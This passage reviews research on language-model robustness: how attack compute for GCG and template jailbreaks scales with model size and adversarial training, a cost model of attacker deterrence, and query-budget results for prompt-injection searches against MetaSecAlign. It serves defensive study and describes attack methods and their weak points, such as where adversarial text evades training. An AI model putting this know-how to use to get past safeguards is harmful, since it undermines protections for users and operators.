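*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), is the largest study of how the compute needed for an attack changes with model size. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, mostly on two-way classification tasks like the spam detection that He and colleagues used. Larger models take more compute to run, so attacking them can take more compute even if they are no more robust. To correct for this, they divide the attack's compute by the compute used to pretrain the model.

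The Qwen2.5 results above also change under the same correction. If pretraining compute grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the compute needed for GCG relative to pretraining rose by only about a third between the smallest and largest models, while the relative compute needed for the template attack fell by about four fifths.

Howe and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. In a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Using more compute for the attack, however, raised the success rate smoothly on every model.

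Howe and colleagues used 1,000 examples in each round of adversarial training, drawn from clean data and a growing pool of attacked examples. Five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more in total.

They then compare the two sides' spending. For spam, they plot the compute that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the compute that the defender has spent on adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, each model size gives roughly a straight line, so the attacker's compute *A* depends on the defender's compute *D* as

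$$A \propto D^{s}$$

The slope *s* was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who doubled the training compute would force the attacker to use only 1.4 times as much compute as before.

The lines for larger models lie higher, however, so the same amount of defence compute forces the attacker to use more. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of very large models could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues, but that is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters. The slope also shows only how attack compute grows with defence compute. A defender runs adversarial training once for each checkpoint, while an attacker may have to run the attack again for every request, so a defence with a poor slope can still be worthwhile.

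Adversarial training protects models less reliably when the attack changes. Training against GCG suffixes protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker suffix attack. When the adversarial text came shortly before the end of the prompt, larger models kept most of their protection but smaller ones lost much of it. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, though Howe and colleagues ran that test with only one random seed. An attacker who knows what the training covered would try the beginning first.

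Howe and colleagues' tasks leave out much of what makes chat models hard to defend. In spam filtering, for example, each message has one correct label and the model can't refuse too often. None of the attacks rewrites a request in persuasive prose. In the study's one test of harmful requests to chat models, larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust, but those models weren't adversarially trained. Howe and colleagues also used GCG to generate the training attacks, and they point out that latent-space attacks, which need less compute, might improve the defender's slope.

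### When a higher cost is worth having

A defence can deter an attacker without stopping every attack. Suppose a harmful answer is worth *V* to the attacker, and an attack that costs *c* succeeds with probability *R*(*c*). For an attacker who can spend at most *B*, the attack is not worth trying if

$$V\,R(c) \le c \quad\text{for every } c \le B$$

where *R* describes the best attack available at each cost. A defence has achieved something useful if this condition holds with it and fails without it. Short of that, it still helps if it lowers *R*(*B*) substantially while the model answers as many harmless requests as before.

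By this standard, the compute costs measured so far are much too low to deter anyone. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed 3 to 10 hours on one GPU to run GCG on 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. At $1.50 an hour, the A100 price *MixAT* uses for its training costs, each request costs between two and eight cents. Even a hundredfold increase would keep the attack below $10 per request. That might deter somebody who wants a batch of scam emails, but not somebody who wants help with a weapon. The templates cost so little because other people can copy a working prompt for free.

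Queries can be scarcer than compute, since a company may block an account after repeated suspicious messages. MetaSecAlign shows how much the attacker's budget then matters. It is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3-70B, and Nasr and colleagues attacked both models on the same 80 agent tasks:

| Attack | Llama-3.3-70B | MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made injection | 35% | 5% |
| Search with up to 800 queries | 100% | 96% |
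| Median number of queries in successful searches | 14 | 37 |

The training clearly helps against an attacker who pastes in a known injection, but it is almost useless against one who can make 800 queries. An attacker would have needed 14 queries to break about half the tasks on the original model, and 37 on MetaSecAlign. A service that reliably blocked attackers after 20 attempts would therefore benefit from the training, provided that the attackers couldn't open new accounts or practise on their own copy of the model.

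Hiring skilled attackers costs more than running any of these searches. Red-teamers needed 17 minutes for each successful attack on the LAT model, which at ordinary wages costs far more than a few minutes on a GPU. But that study had no unhardened model for comparison, so nobody knows how many of those minutes the training added. To find out, researchers would have to give people of similar skill the same time on the hardened and unhardened models, and let them choose their own attacks.
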